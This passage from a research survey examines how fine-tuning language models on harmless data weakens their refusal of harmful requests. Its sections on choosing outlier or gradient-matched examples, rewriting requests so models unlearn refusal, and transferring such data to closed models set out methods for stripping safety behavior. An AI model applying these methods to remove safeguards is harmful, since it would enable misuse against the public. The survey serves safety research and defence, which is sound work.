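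Training for longer has no such consistent effect. Fraser and colleagues found that more passes through the data raised harmfulness further or left it elevated, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw it rise and then fall. Qi and colleagues found that more passes did not necessarily add to the damage. They suspect that a model trained for too long on the same data also gets worse at answering harmful requests. The three studies used different tasks and settings, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

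The fine-tuning task affects the attack success rate, but the safest task differs between models. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models at the higher learning rate, then measured average attack success rates over three sets of harmful requests. Llama3-8B-Instruct did worst after training on the GSM8K math problems, at 30.96%, and best after translation, at 13.96%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K was the safest of the seven tasks, at 15.63%. The starting model made a bigger difference than the task. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 averaged 78.75% across the seven tasks, compared with about 20% for the other two models. Much of that gap existed before fine-tuning. On one of the three test sets, the original Mistral model had an attack success rate of 65.5%, compared with 12.75% for Llama and 9.5% for Qwen.

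Low-rank training (LoRA) can reduce the damage. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on Dolly and got an attack success rate of 15.96% with full fine-tuning and 3.72% with LoRA. They attribute the difference to LoRA's smaller change to the weights. But Fraser, Hawkins, Zhang and their colleagues all found substantial safety losses with LoRA. Hawkins and colleagues also repeated some runs with the LoRA correction scaled to a quarter of its usual strength, and safety still shifted.

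A customer can also change the prompt without retraining. The program that runs a chat model inserts each request into a prompt template, a fixed pattern of text that may include a system prompt. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) recommend leaving safety instructions out of the template during fine-tuning and adding them when the model is in use. In their experiments with Llama 2-Chat, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, this significantly reduced the rise in unsafe behavior after training on GSM8K, medical conversations and a general instruction dataset. Many people would instead use one template throughout, as Qi and colleagues did to make a fair comparison.

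### Is the data or the training procedure at fault?

Kim and colleagues argue that much of the safety loss reported in published work comes from poor training settings. By adjusting the learning rate, batch size and length of training, they reduced the attack success rate of Llama-2-7b-Chat after training on Dolly from 15.96% to 4.62%. With Alpaca as the training data, the rate fell from 18.46% to 8.08%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of how well it follows ordinary instructions, rose slightly with Dolly and fell slightly with Alpaca.

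The same approach also helped two models that had lost much more of their safety behavior. When the models were trained on Dolly, it cut the attack success rate from 63.46% to 13.27% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.04% to 18.27% for Microsoft's Phi-3. Kim and colleagues then kept a running average of the weights during training, which stops the model from moving abruptly away from its starting point. This lowered the rates to 3.08% for Qwen and 1.54% for Phi-3 without any extra safety data.

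In another test, Kim and colleagues added random noise to the model's weights without any training. With enough noise, the model stopped refusing, while its general usefulness declined only slowly. Refusal therefore seems easier to disturb than ordinary ability, whatever the cause.

Careful settings have drawbacks, however. The adjusted Llama model answered fewer harmless requests in a test of complex prompts, where its score fell from 80.48% to 74.76%. Disguised harmful requests still succeeded 48.85% of the time, down from 57.50%. MT-Bench measures general conversation, not the customer's own task. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on the task and generally found it higher at the learning rate that did more damage to safety, so a customer may have to give up some accuracy for somewhat better safety.

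The data matters too. When Kim and colleagues trained on Orca, another public instruction dataset, the attack success rate was 0.0% with 15,000 examples and 0.19% with 50,000. Fraser and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, keeping the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replacing the answers with ones the Llama model had written before fine-tuning. Under the same training procedure, fine-tuning on the model's own answers did much less damage than fine-tuning on the original ones. So the loss of safety depends on how far the new answers differ from what the model would have written, as well as on how aggressively the model is trained on them.

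Better training settings are a sensible first defense against accidental loss of safety behavior, since they work even when no one knows which examples are responsible. They don't explain why refusal is so fragile. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks*, attack success sometimes reaches its ceiling after only 100 harmless examples. The paper lists aggressive settings as one of several rival explanations and proposes another, based on the model's internal workings.

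### How far to trust the scores

In a 2025 paper at the LLMSEC workshop on language-model security, Fraser and colleagues tested how much safety scores vary for trivial reasons. They trained the same Llama model on Dolly several times with the same settings, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the training program's random choices and that researchers wouldn't normally think worth reporting. After four passes through the data, one run complied with 73% of the 440 harmful requests and another with 82%, a difference of about 40 requests.

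Scores also vary between runs of the same model. Chat models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Fraser and colleagues ran the same test five times and found that results varied more for one fine-tuned model than for the original. One model scolded the user for requesting an insult aimed at Asian students but wrote one on another attempt. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmfulness of the Llama models but made no clear difference to the Mistral models.

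The model that judges the responses can also introduce errors. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained some models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, and these models then answered harmful requests with a single letter or word. The safety classifier Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless responses as unsafe, so the models' inability to answer properly was recorded as a loss of safety. Even for ordinary responses, Llama Guard's ratings did not match those of the SORRY-Bench judge, which decides whether a model complied. The conclusions also changed with the choice of harmful requests.

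A fine-tuned model can also produce worse output even if it refuses more often than the original. Fraser and colleagues found this with the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, which sometimes wrote threats and insults of a kind they had not seen before fine-tuning.

The basic finding still holds up well. Fraser and colleagues saw compliance rise in both open models on both datasets with every seed they used. Increases as large as the 26 points that Qi and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca are also much larger than the variation between seeds. The effect of the learning rate is credible because several groups found it in different models. For Kim and colleagues' claim that better settings help, the 50-point improvement for Qwen is stronger evidence than the 11-point improvement for Llama.

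If researchers trained each model only once, a small difference, such as one defense scoring five points better than another, could be luck. Comparing percentages from different papers is also not a sound way to rank models or datasets when the papers use different requests, judges and temperatures.

### Audio models

A spoken training example can resemble something harmful in sound as well as in meaning, so it can sound similar even if its words are innocent. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, studied three models that take spoken input. In each, an encoder turns the sound into a representation, which further components pass to a language model. Fine-tuning changes the language model but not the encoder.

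Roh and colleagues trained the models on harmless spoken questions with answers, then tested them on harmful requests read aloud by a speech synthesizer. Training on randomly chosen data raised the attack success rate in most conditions, but the results were erratic. For Kimi-Audio, the rate was 4.62% before training, 2.88% after training on a random half of the main dataset, and 32.69% after training on a random three-quarters. This variation could be partly noise.

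They also compared random samples with the samples closest to harmful requests, either in what the speaker said or in how the recording sounded. The table shows the results of training on a quarter of the main dataset.

| Model | Before training | Random samples | Closest in meaning | Closest in sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62% | 5.38% | 87.12% | 34.62% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 13.85% | 20.19% | 2.88% |
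| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 5.19% | 9.42% | 23.46% |

Samples similar in meaning to the harmful requests did the most damage to Kimi-Audio's safety, while samples similar in sound did more damage to Qwen2.5-Omni's. Samples that sounded like the harmful requests made Audio Flamingo 3 safer. Roh and colleagues attribute these differences to how each model processes speech. Audio Flamingo 3 compresses the encoder's output and discards much of the detail about the voice, while Qwen2.5-Omni passes the output to the language model nearly unchanged. This explanation fits the results, but three models are too few to test it properly, and all three use encoders from the same family. A single synthesizer read all the harmful requests, so "similar in sound" may partly mean "similar to that synthetic voice".

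The form of the data mattered even when the words were identical. For Audio Flamingo 3, training on the quarter closest in meaning led to an attack success rate of 20.19% when the samples were audio and 2.12% when they were transcripts. For Qwen2.5-Omni, transcripts did more damage, with a rate of 16.35% against 9.42% for audio. A company therefore can't assume that a dataset is safe as audio because it was safe as text. As in the work of Lyu and colleagues, safety instructions helped. A system prompt telling the models to refuse harmful requests brought the attack success rate of the most damaged versions close to 0% on the main test.

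Experiments with unselected data show that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety behavior, and they give an idea of how much an ordinary customer's model might lose. But the average effect of ordinary data is a poor guide to how much safety behavior someone could remove by choosing the data, since two quarters of the same harmless dataset had very different effects on Kimi-Audio.

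## Experiments with harmless data chosen or rewritten to weaken refusal

In 2024, He and colleagues studied which harmless examples weaken a model's safety behavior when used for fine-tuning. They picked 100 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly that most resembled a few openly harmful ones, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on them. They wanted to help developers find and avoid such data, but an attacker could use the same method to choose data that weakens safety behavior.

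### Choosing examples that resemble harmful ones

He and colleagues measured resemblance to harmful examples in two ways, each similar to an attack on image classifiers. Representation matching picks harmless examples whose representations are close to those of harmful requests with compliant answers, much as feature collision places a poisoned image's representation close to its target's. Gradient matching compares gradients instead, like the attack of the same name by Geiping and colleagues. It favors examples that would push the model toward the harmful answers and away from refusals of the same requests.

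The harmful examples used for comparison all concerned illegal activities, while the 520 test requests covered many kinds of harm. GPT-3.5 scored each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of responses that scored 5, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 examples chosen by representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
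| 100 examples chosen by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| The whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 0%. Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples raised it to 65.8%, and either selection from Alpaca raised it about as much. With Dolly, the gradient selection raised the rate more than the representation selection did, but its results had a standard deviation of 17.4 percentage points between runs. It also raised the rate more than the whole Dolly dataset did, but that difference could be due to chance or to the different training schedules.

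Gradient matching was more dependable overall than representation matching. On the GSM8K math problems, representation matching got the order backwards. Training on the 100 problems it placed closest to harmful examples led to an attack success rate of 18.3%, compared with 47.3% for the 100 farthest away. Gradient matching ranked the problems correctly, with attack success rates of 53.4% for its top 100, 41.0% for a random 100 and 19.4% for its bottom 100. The model was slightly less accurate on new math problems after training on the safer bottom 100 (19.2%) than after training on the top or random 100 (21.0% for each).

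Similarity to harmful examples, even when measured by gradients, was not enough by itself to identify the data that weakened refusal. When He and colleagues left refusals out of the comparison, the 100 Dolly examples most similar to the harmful ones raised the attack success rate to only 4.9%, while the 100 least similar raised it to 47.9%. The choice of harmful examples also mattered, since using hate speech instead of illegal activities reduced the rate for the most similar Alpaca examples from 66.5% to 40.2%.

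### Lists and math

Many of the chosen examples were lists or math. All the top Alpaca examples chosen by the representation method were lists or bullet points. The gradient method's selection was more varied, but 45 of its top 100 were requests for a list. With hate speech as the reference, 32 of the top 100 were math or unit-conversion questions.

He and colleagues then tested the effect of format directly. Training on 100 random list examples from Alpaca gave an attack success rate of 39.4%, and 100 random math examples gave 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for random examples of any kind. Rewriting the answers in random examples as lists raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. This is the strongest evidence that format matters, because the questions stayed the same. The researchers suggest that such training leads the model to begin its response with the first item of a list where it would previously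 have begun with an apology.

They also compared gradients and found that list examples had, on average, a slightly positive cosine similarity to harmful examples (0.05), as did GSM8K problems (0.01), while random examples had a slightly negative one (about −0.04). The signs agree with the dot-product formula for the effect of one training step. The sizes predict the damage less well, since random GSM8K problems did about as much damage as random lists with a fifth of the similarity.

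### Results on other models

The 100 Alpaca examples chosen with Llama-2-7B-Chat also damaged models that had played no part in choosing them.

| Model | Random | Chosen by representation | Chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 28.8% | 71.8% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Chat | 25.9% | 57.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 34.2% | 49.3% | 48.8% |

An attacker could therefore choose data with an open model and use it to fine-tune another model whose weights are hidden. The chosen data's advantage over random data was smaller on Gemma, which comes from a different developer, partly because random data did more damage there.

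Other researchers have had mixed results with the gradient method. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, used it to choose 1,000 examples at a time. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the chosen Alpaca examples and tested it on one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 28.5%, close to the 26.25% for random Alpaca examples. With Dolly, the rate was 75.75% for the chosen examples and 21.5% for random ones. The differences for Dolly were similarly large on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5.

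Part of the Dolly effect may come from content that is not quite harmless. Zhang and colleagues also ranked examples by the probability of being unsafe that the safety classifier Llama Guard assigned them. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-ranked Dolly examples raised the attack success rate to 82.5% on Llama-3 and 80.0% on Qwen2.5, slightly more than the gradient selection did. Dolly contains some mildly improper material, including advice on faking a fever to stay home from school, and a stricter content filter could remove it. But on Llama-3.1 the rate reached only 40.75% with the classifier-ranked examples, so content can't fully explain the gradient method's results.

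The Alpaca selection had even less effect in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, who used it as a comparison for their own data. On the same 520 requests that He and colleagues had used, Llama-3.1-8B's mean harmfulness score was 1.59 after training on the selection, compared with 1.13 after ordinary Alpaca training. The corresponding scores were 1.20 and 1.04 for Llama-3.2-3B, and 1.04 and 1.00 for Qwen3-4B. The newer models may not be the only reason for the weaker effect, because Wang and colleagues trained with LoRA, whereas He and colleagues changed all the weights. The 71% figure comes from one dataset and a model from 2023. Careful selection may not always be necessary, since *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports comparable damage from random examples.

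### Outliers, with no harmful examples for comparison

An attacker may be able to choose the fine-tuning data without using any harmful examples. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) searched Alpaca and Dolly for statistical outliers, meaning examples with an unusually strong influence on the model's weights. They reasoned that a safety-trained model is adapted to a certain range of text, and that fine-tuning it on examples far outside this range might make it behave unsafely.

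Over 90% of the examples selected in the first attempt were very short answers. A few appeared to be stray words left in by the people who compiled the dataset. Training on these answers weakened refusal, probably because a one-word answer concentrates the training on the first word of the response, where a refusal would begin. But it also made the model nearly useless. When asked to recommend an addictive medicine, a model trained on one-token answers replied only "Cocaine." On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of ordinary instruction-following, models trained on the short answers scored about 1.6, down from 5.4 for the original.

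Guan and colleagues then corrected the selection for length. Training on the newly selected examples harmed safety more and usefulness much less. The table gives Llama-2-7B-Chat's mean harmfulness on a five-point scale after training on 100 examples, with its MT-Bench score in parentheses.

| Training data | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 1.13 (3.61) | 1.21 (2.91) |
| Gradient method of He and colleagues | 3.52 (4.06) | 3.40 (4.01) |
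| Outliers, corrected for length | 3.47 (3.85) | 3.71 (3.48) |

Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave a harmfulness score of 3.55, so the outliers did comparable damage. Every version in the table was less useful than the original model, but models trained on all of Alpaca (3.92) or Dolly (3.36) were too, so choosing outliers seems to reduce usefulness only slightly more than training on a full dataset does. Still, 100 examples are too few to teach a model a particular task, and an attacker who wants the model to look like a genuine customer's would need to add data for that task.

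In one experiment, Guan and colleagues trained the model on the outliers first and then on 2,000 clinical questions with answers. The harmfulness score remained between 2.78 and 3.39, depending on the learning rate in the second stage, compared with 1.31 for a model that had only the clinical training. Examples chosen by the method of He and colleagues did less lasting damage, with scores of 1.62 to 2.13. Another experiment was closer to the situation of an attacker who controls only a small part of someone else's data. The outliers made up just 1% of a larger Dolly sample, and the model still became more harmful than one trained only on random Dolly examples.

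Three safety classifiers, Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and WildGuard, flagged 91 to 95 of 100 openly harmful examples but none of the 100 outliers. Adding as few as five safety examples consistently reduced the harmfulness score, and examples that explicitly refused a harmful request worked better than neutral, harmless answers. A defense that alternated between the customer's data and refusals kept the score between 1.01 and 1.52.

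Being an outlier may not be what makes an example harmful. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that 100 examples from a cluster of mutually similar list questions did about 16% more damage than examples chosen for their closeness to harmful ones. The surface features of harmful examples also vary between experiments. Zhang and colleagues found that the Dolly examples their method rated riskiest tended to have long answers to open-ended questions, while those with short factual answers drawn from a supplied passage were rated among the safest. Short answers, long answers, lists and math have all done damage in some experiment, so a provider can't rely on any one of these features to spot dangerous data.

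### Harmless requests that the model refuses at first

Wang and colleagues altered the requests instead. Openly harmful fine-tuning trains a model to answer requests it at first refuses. Training on harmless requests can produce the same change if the model wrongly refuses them at first and is then trained on ordinary, good answers. The safety risk is that the model may become less inclined to refuse in general, rather than learning only to answer those requests.

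To find out, they took harmless requests, added words that tend to make a model cautious, and kept the original answers. They varied the number of added words and put them always at the start, always at the end, or scattered through the request. Each cell of the table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused the altered requests before training, followed by its attack success rate on harmful requests after training.

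| Position of the added words | Fewest words | More words | Most words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% → 13% | 81% → 9% | 100% → 17% |
| End | 72% → 9% | 64% → 6% | 94% → 5% |
| Scattered | 33% → 11% | 43% → 32% | 91% → 69% |

The initial refusal rate alone is a poor predictor of the damage. With the most words added, the model initially refused 94% of the requests in one version and 91% in the other, yet the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 5% when the words were at the end and 69% when the same words were scattered. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to a shortcut the model can learn when the words are always in one place, which is to ignore that place and keep refusing everything else. Scattered words allow no such simple rule, so its refusals weaken more broadly. Scattering was not enough when few words were added, because the model had refused only a third of those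 requests and so had little to unlearn. Each result comes from a single run, but a 64-point gap is unlikely to be due to the random seed.

They then rewrote whole requests, so that no particular word or position would reveal the change, and trained three models on the rewritten data. The table shows mean harmfulness scores on the 520 test requests.

| Model | Ordinary Alpaca data | Rewritten requests | Openly harmful data |
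|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

Fine-tuning on the rewritten requests clearly weakened refusal, though far less than openly harmful data did. On the smaller Llama model, the targeted rewrites led to an attack success rate of 94%, measured by keywords, compared with 16% for plain paraphrases of the same kind of data, so rewriting alone was not the main cause. The larger Llama model refused 3.5% of ordinary harmless requests after training and 3.0% before, so the loss of refusals was not due to a general breakdown of the model.

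In another experiment, Wang and colleagues made four versions of the same 100 requests and kept the answers the same. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four versions. After training on each version, its harmfulness scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively, compared with 1.00 after training on the original requests. The more often training made the model answer requests it had previously refused, the more its refusal of harmful requests weakened.

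The attack success rate also depended on the share of examples that were rewritten, rising mostly after more than half were rewritten. In a set of 1,000 examples, the keyword attack success rate was 11% with 100 rewritten, 15% with 500, 30% with 700, 72% with 900 and 94% with all of them. A poisoner who can contribute only a few percent of the data would gain little from this method.

Yet adding ordinary data to a full set of 1,000 rewritten examples was much less protective. With 2,000 dialogue summaries added, the attack success rate was 96%, although the mean harmfulness score fell from 2.47 to 1.90. With 2,000 math problems added, the rate fell to 56% and the score to 1.53. The rewritten examples made up only a third of these mixtures, yet they had previously done little damage at a much higher share. Their number may matter more than their share, or ordinary instructions may counteract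 them better than summaries and math do because those instructions are more like the rewritten requests. The experiments don't separate these explanations, so a provider shouldn't assume that a large amount of ordinary data makes a smaller amount of altered data safe.

Wang and colleagues also tried an important control twice, pairing the same rewritten requests with refusals. If the harm comes from training the model to answer what it used to refuse, this training should leave safety intact. Both resulting models refused every harmful request, but one also refused every harmless request and the other refused 66.5% of them. With so many harmless requests refused, the control failed to show whether the harm depends on training toward answers rather than refusals, and the researchers call the question unresolved.

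*LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) also reports a loss of refusal after training on altered harmless data. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports the same loss in several OpenAI models after preference training on harmless pairs.

### Do the classifier methods carry over?

Feature collision is a poor explanation for representation matching, which selects examples by closeness but lacks the conflict that makes feature collision work. The poisoned frog picture moves the boundary because the network classifies it as an airplane but it is labeled "frog". A harmless list near a harmful answer creates no such conflict, since the model would already write harmless lists. He and colleagues also changed every weight, so there was no frozen feature extractor to exploit. Closeness doesn't easily explain their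 GSM8K result, in which the closest examples did the least damage. The success on Alpaca may be due more to the list format, which is common in both harmful instructions and the selected examples.

Gradient matching is better supported. The reasoning about aligned gradients applies to chat models as well as classifiers, and the method ranked examples sensibly on all three datasets that He and colleagues tried, although it needed refusals as a second point of comparison. But data can weaken refusal without closely matching harmful training. Wang and colleagues compared the weight changes from different kinds of training and found that those from their rewritten requests were barely closer to those from openly harmful data than the original requests' were, with cosine similarities of 0.14 against 0.11 for one harmful dataset and 0.30 against 0.29 for another. The gap was wider in the small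 part of the weights where the rewritten and original requests differed most, at 0.13 against 0.04 for the first dataset. The part of the change that weakens refusal may therefore be small, and an overall comparison of gradients could easily miss it.

The harmless requests of Wang and colleagues most closely resemble a third kind of attack, backdoors with correct labels. Turner and colleagues altered pictures of birds to make them hard for a network to recognize, and Wan and colleagues looked for positive texts that a model tended to classify as negative. The harmless requests are hard in the same sense, because the supplied answer is right and the model's first response is wrong, which gives training something to correct. A backdoor attacker, however, wants the model to learn a shortcut from that correction, so that it responds to the trigger and behaves normally everywhere else. An attacker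 who wants a general loss of refusal has to keep the model from learning such a shortcut, which is why words in a fixed place did so little damage.

These experiments have no real equivalent to the invisible changes to pixels. He et al. and Guan et al. only select examples from an existing dataset, so they are limited to what it contains. Wang et al. change the text visibly, and some of their rewritten requests are awkward English. The experiments measure refusal across hundreds of requests, so they give no evidence that an attacker could use harmless data to make a model answer one chosen request and still refuse the rest.

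The attacks also differ in how much of the data the attacker controls. Gradient matching against image classifiers succeeded with 1% of the training data or less. Most of the experiments on refusal train only on the selected or rewritten examples, which fits a dishonest customer who controls the whole dataset. There is less evidence for a poisoner who controls a small part of it, and that evidence is mixed. Guan and colleagues found an effect at 1%, while Wang and colleagues found little at 10%.

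The comparison with clean-label poisoning is therefore a fair description of the result, because the examples look normal, the answers are correct, and the trained model behaves in a way its owner did not intend. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, draw the same parallel for harmless-looking examples they found in Tulu 3, a large public collection of fine-tuning data. They add that only the effect is similar, since no attacker wrote those examples. They also expect detectors built for image classifiers to be poorly suited to such data, because those detectors are designed to find poisons that share a label and form a separate cluster.

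How much of this applies to the strongest current models is unknown. Experiments by He and colleagues used only open models that already had a public version without safety training, to avoid creating new risks. Guan and colleagues tested models as large as a Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, and Wang and colleagues used nothing larger than 8 billion. The newest commercial models in this group of studies are GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, which Yoon and colleagues tested with preference training rather than selected or rewritten examples. Newer models may also depend less on outright refusal, as OpenAI's do since it began rewarding safe answers. None of these experiments measures whether harmless data weakens that kind of training as easily.

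## Theory and internal measurements of why refusal weakens

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why harmless data weakens refusal. These explanations differ on what goes wrong in the model, so they predict that different remedies will work.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What should prevent or repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient conflict | Some harmless examples push the weights toward harmful answers or away from refusals | Removing those examples |
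| Shallow alignment | Safety training mostly changed the first few tokens of the answer, and fine-tuning changes them again | Holding those tokens steady, or training refusal deeper into the answer |
| Curvature | Training sets off in a harmless direction but bends toward the weights that refusal depends on | Blocking the bend throughout training |
| Output routing | The model still recognizes a harmful request, but its last layers no longer turn this into a refusal | Protecting the last layers, or retraining briefly on refusals |

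*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other possible explanations, including "elasticity", a model's tendency to revert toward its original training, which used far more data. More than one explanation may be right, since shallow alignment, for example, concerns token positions in the answer and output routing concerns the layers of the network.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

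Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins, which can be enough to produce most of its effect. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base version, which had no safety training, begin its answers with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. This happens because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one, a pattern that models learn from ordinary writing.

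The probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is a product:

$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_1\mid x)\;p(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1),$$

where *h*₁ is the first token and *h*₍>1₎ the rest. If training makes the first factor almost zero, the whole product is almost zero, even if the second factor is close to 1. But then anything that raises the first factor also brings back the rest of the answer. When Qi, Panda and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. They also compared the chat model's predictions with the base model's, token by token, and found that the largest differences were in the first few tokens.

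The best evidence comes from an experiment that protected those tokens by penalizing the model during fine-tuning for departing from its original predictions. The penalty was strong for the first five tokens and weak for the rest. Ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the penalty, the rate reached only 3.2%, and the score for summaries was almost as good (50.1 against 51.7). The result was similar for writing database queries. For math problems, ordinary fine-tuning raised the attack success rate only to 3.3%, and the penalty reduced accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. Gemma-1.1-7B lost almost no safety on any of the three tasks, even without the penalty.

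Safety training can affect more than the first few tokens of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. When they started its answer with five harmful tokens, the model continued harmfully only 2.8% of the time. It also lost less safety than the original model when they fine-tuned it on harmless data, though openly harmful data could still make it unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form between the 20th and 100th tokens of the answer. How well shallow safety training explains weakened refusal in a particular model therefore depends on how its developer trained it.

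### Training that bends toward refusal

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from a puzzle. Refusal seems to depend on a small number of directions among billions of weights. A math dataset should push the weights in some unrelated direction and almost miss them. The researchers' answer is that training doesn't follow a straight line. Write *g* for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, *H* for the matrix that describes how this gradient changes as the weights move, and *t* for the length of training. Then, early in training,

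$$\theta(t)-\theta(0)\approx -t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg.$$

If *g* has no component along the directions that refusal depends on, the first term does no damage. But *Hg* may have such a component, and the weights then drift along those directions in proportion to *t*². The damage to refusal grows with the square of the drift, so it is proportional to *t*⁴. Doubling a short training run would multiply the damage by 16, which could make a smooth process look like a sudden collapse. If *g* does point partly along the directions that refusal depends on, the damage begins at once and grows in proportion to *t*². Gradient conflict describes this second case, so the curvature account extends that explanation.

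The proof covers only the beginning of training and assumes that the original model's safety behavior is exactly optimal. Springer and colleagues measured how far the finished weight change lay along the sensitive directions, because measuring the bend itself would take too much computation for a large model. With full fine-tuning, this score was higher for datasets that did more damage, but the score for the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues chose with their gradient method was not clearly different from the score for ordinary data. The other datasets with high scores contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice or openly harmful answers, so the test provides little evidence about data that is harmless in content. With LoRA, the score was not clearly related to harm for any kind of data.

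Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable" under their conditions, but their own results show that these conditions don't always hold. Llama-3.2-3B had a mean harmfulness score of 1.11 before training and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or math.

### Measuring the routing of harmful requests

*When Safety Routing Breaks* also relies on the geometry of the weights, but adds measurements of what the model computes. Its main tool is the Fisher matrix, which describes how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes in its weights. To estimate it, the researchers take *N* requests with fixed answers, compute the gradient *g*ᵢ of each answer's log-probability, and average the products:

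$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,g_i^{\top}.$$

A small change Δ in the weights then alters the predictions by roughly ½ΔᵀFΔ. The eigenvectors of F are directions in weight space, and each one's eigenvalue gives the sensitivity of the predictions along it. If a model has two weights, with a sensitivity of 100 along the first and 1 along the second, moving the first weight by 0.1 alters the predictions by 0.5, while moving the second by 0.1 alters them by 0.005. Researchers call the first direction sharp and the second flat.

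The study estimated one Fisher matrix from 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and another from 100 science questions paired with correct answers. In the original model, the sharpest direction in each block of weights accounted for 49.1% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27.1% for science. The gap was wider in the second-to-last layer, at 71.8% against 22.3%. Refusal therefore seems to depend on fewer directions than scientific knowledge does. However, part of the gap may instead arise because refusals resemble one another more than science answers do, and similar answers produce similar gradients.

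Next, the researchers further trained a Llama 3.1 model on about 10,000 refusals, which made the safety directions roughly 100 times flatter in most layers. When they then fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, the middle layers became flatter still, but sharpness in the last layer rose 11.2-fold. In a comparison model trained on science questions, the same fine-tuning raised the last layer's sharpness for science only 1.2-fold.

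These figures partly reflect the refusal behavior itself. The gradient for an answer is small when the model already assigns that answer a high probability. Extra refusal training makes refusals more likely, which shrinks their gradients, and any fine-tuning that makes refusals less likely enlarges them again. Some of the 11.2-fold rise may therefore be the loss of refusal measured in another way, although that would not explain why the rise was confined to the last layers.

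### Reading and replacing the model's internal state

A second measurement, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to the internal state at each layer, as if the network ended there. The researchers compared the scores of the strongest refusal token and the strongest compliance token at the start of the answer. In the safety-trained model, refusal overtook compliance in the late layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the model still had a refusal signal, and its score rose through the middle and late layers, but compliance rose earlier and higher, so refusal never overtook it.

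To test for causation, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the safety-trained and fine-tuned models on the same harmful request, copied the internal state at one layer from one model into the other, and checked whether refusal or compliance tokens came out ahead. Copying the last layer's state from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of refusal's original lead. Copying in the opposite direction put compliance ahead in the safety-trained model.

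The 96.9% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because only the output step follows the last layer, so replacing that layer's state is almost the same as replacing the prediction. The results for earlier layers are more informative. Copying the state at those layers had less effect, which suggests that the fine-tuned model's later layers can turn a state that would have led to refusal into compliance. However, the researchers copied the state at only one position in the text, so later layers could still draw on the fine-tuned model's own processing of the request. The experiment supports a change late in the network but does not prove that the last layer causes refusal to weaken.

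Other studies support the claim that recognition of harm survives. In *DataShield*, Zhang and colleagues found one direction in Llama3-8B-Instruct's representations that separates harmful from harmless requests, and another that separates compliant answers from refusals. After fine-tuning on harmless data, harmful requests moved far along the compliance direction but only slightly along the harmfulness direction, and their representations remained clearly separate from those of harmless requests. *HARC* (2026) reports that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, where the routing study locates the failure. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn into a harmful answer and read the internal state there, signs that the model recognizes harm become clearer as the answer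 gets longer.

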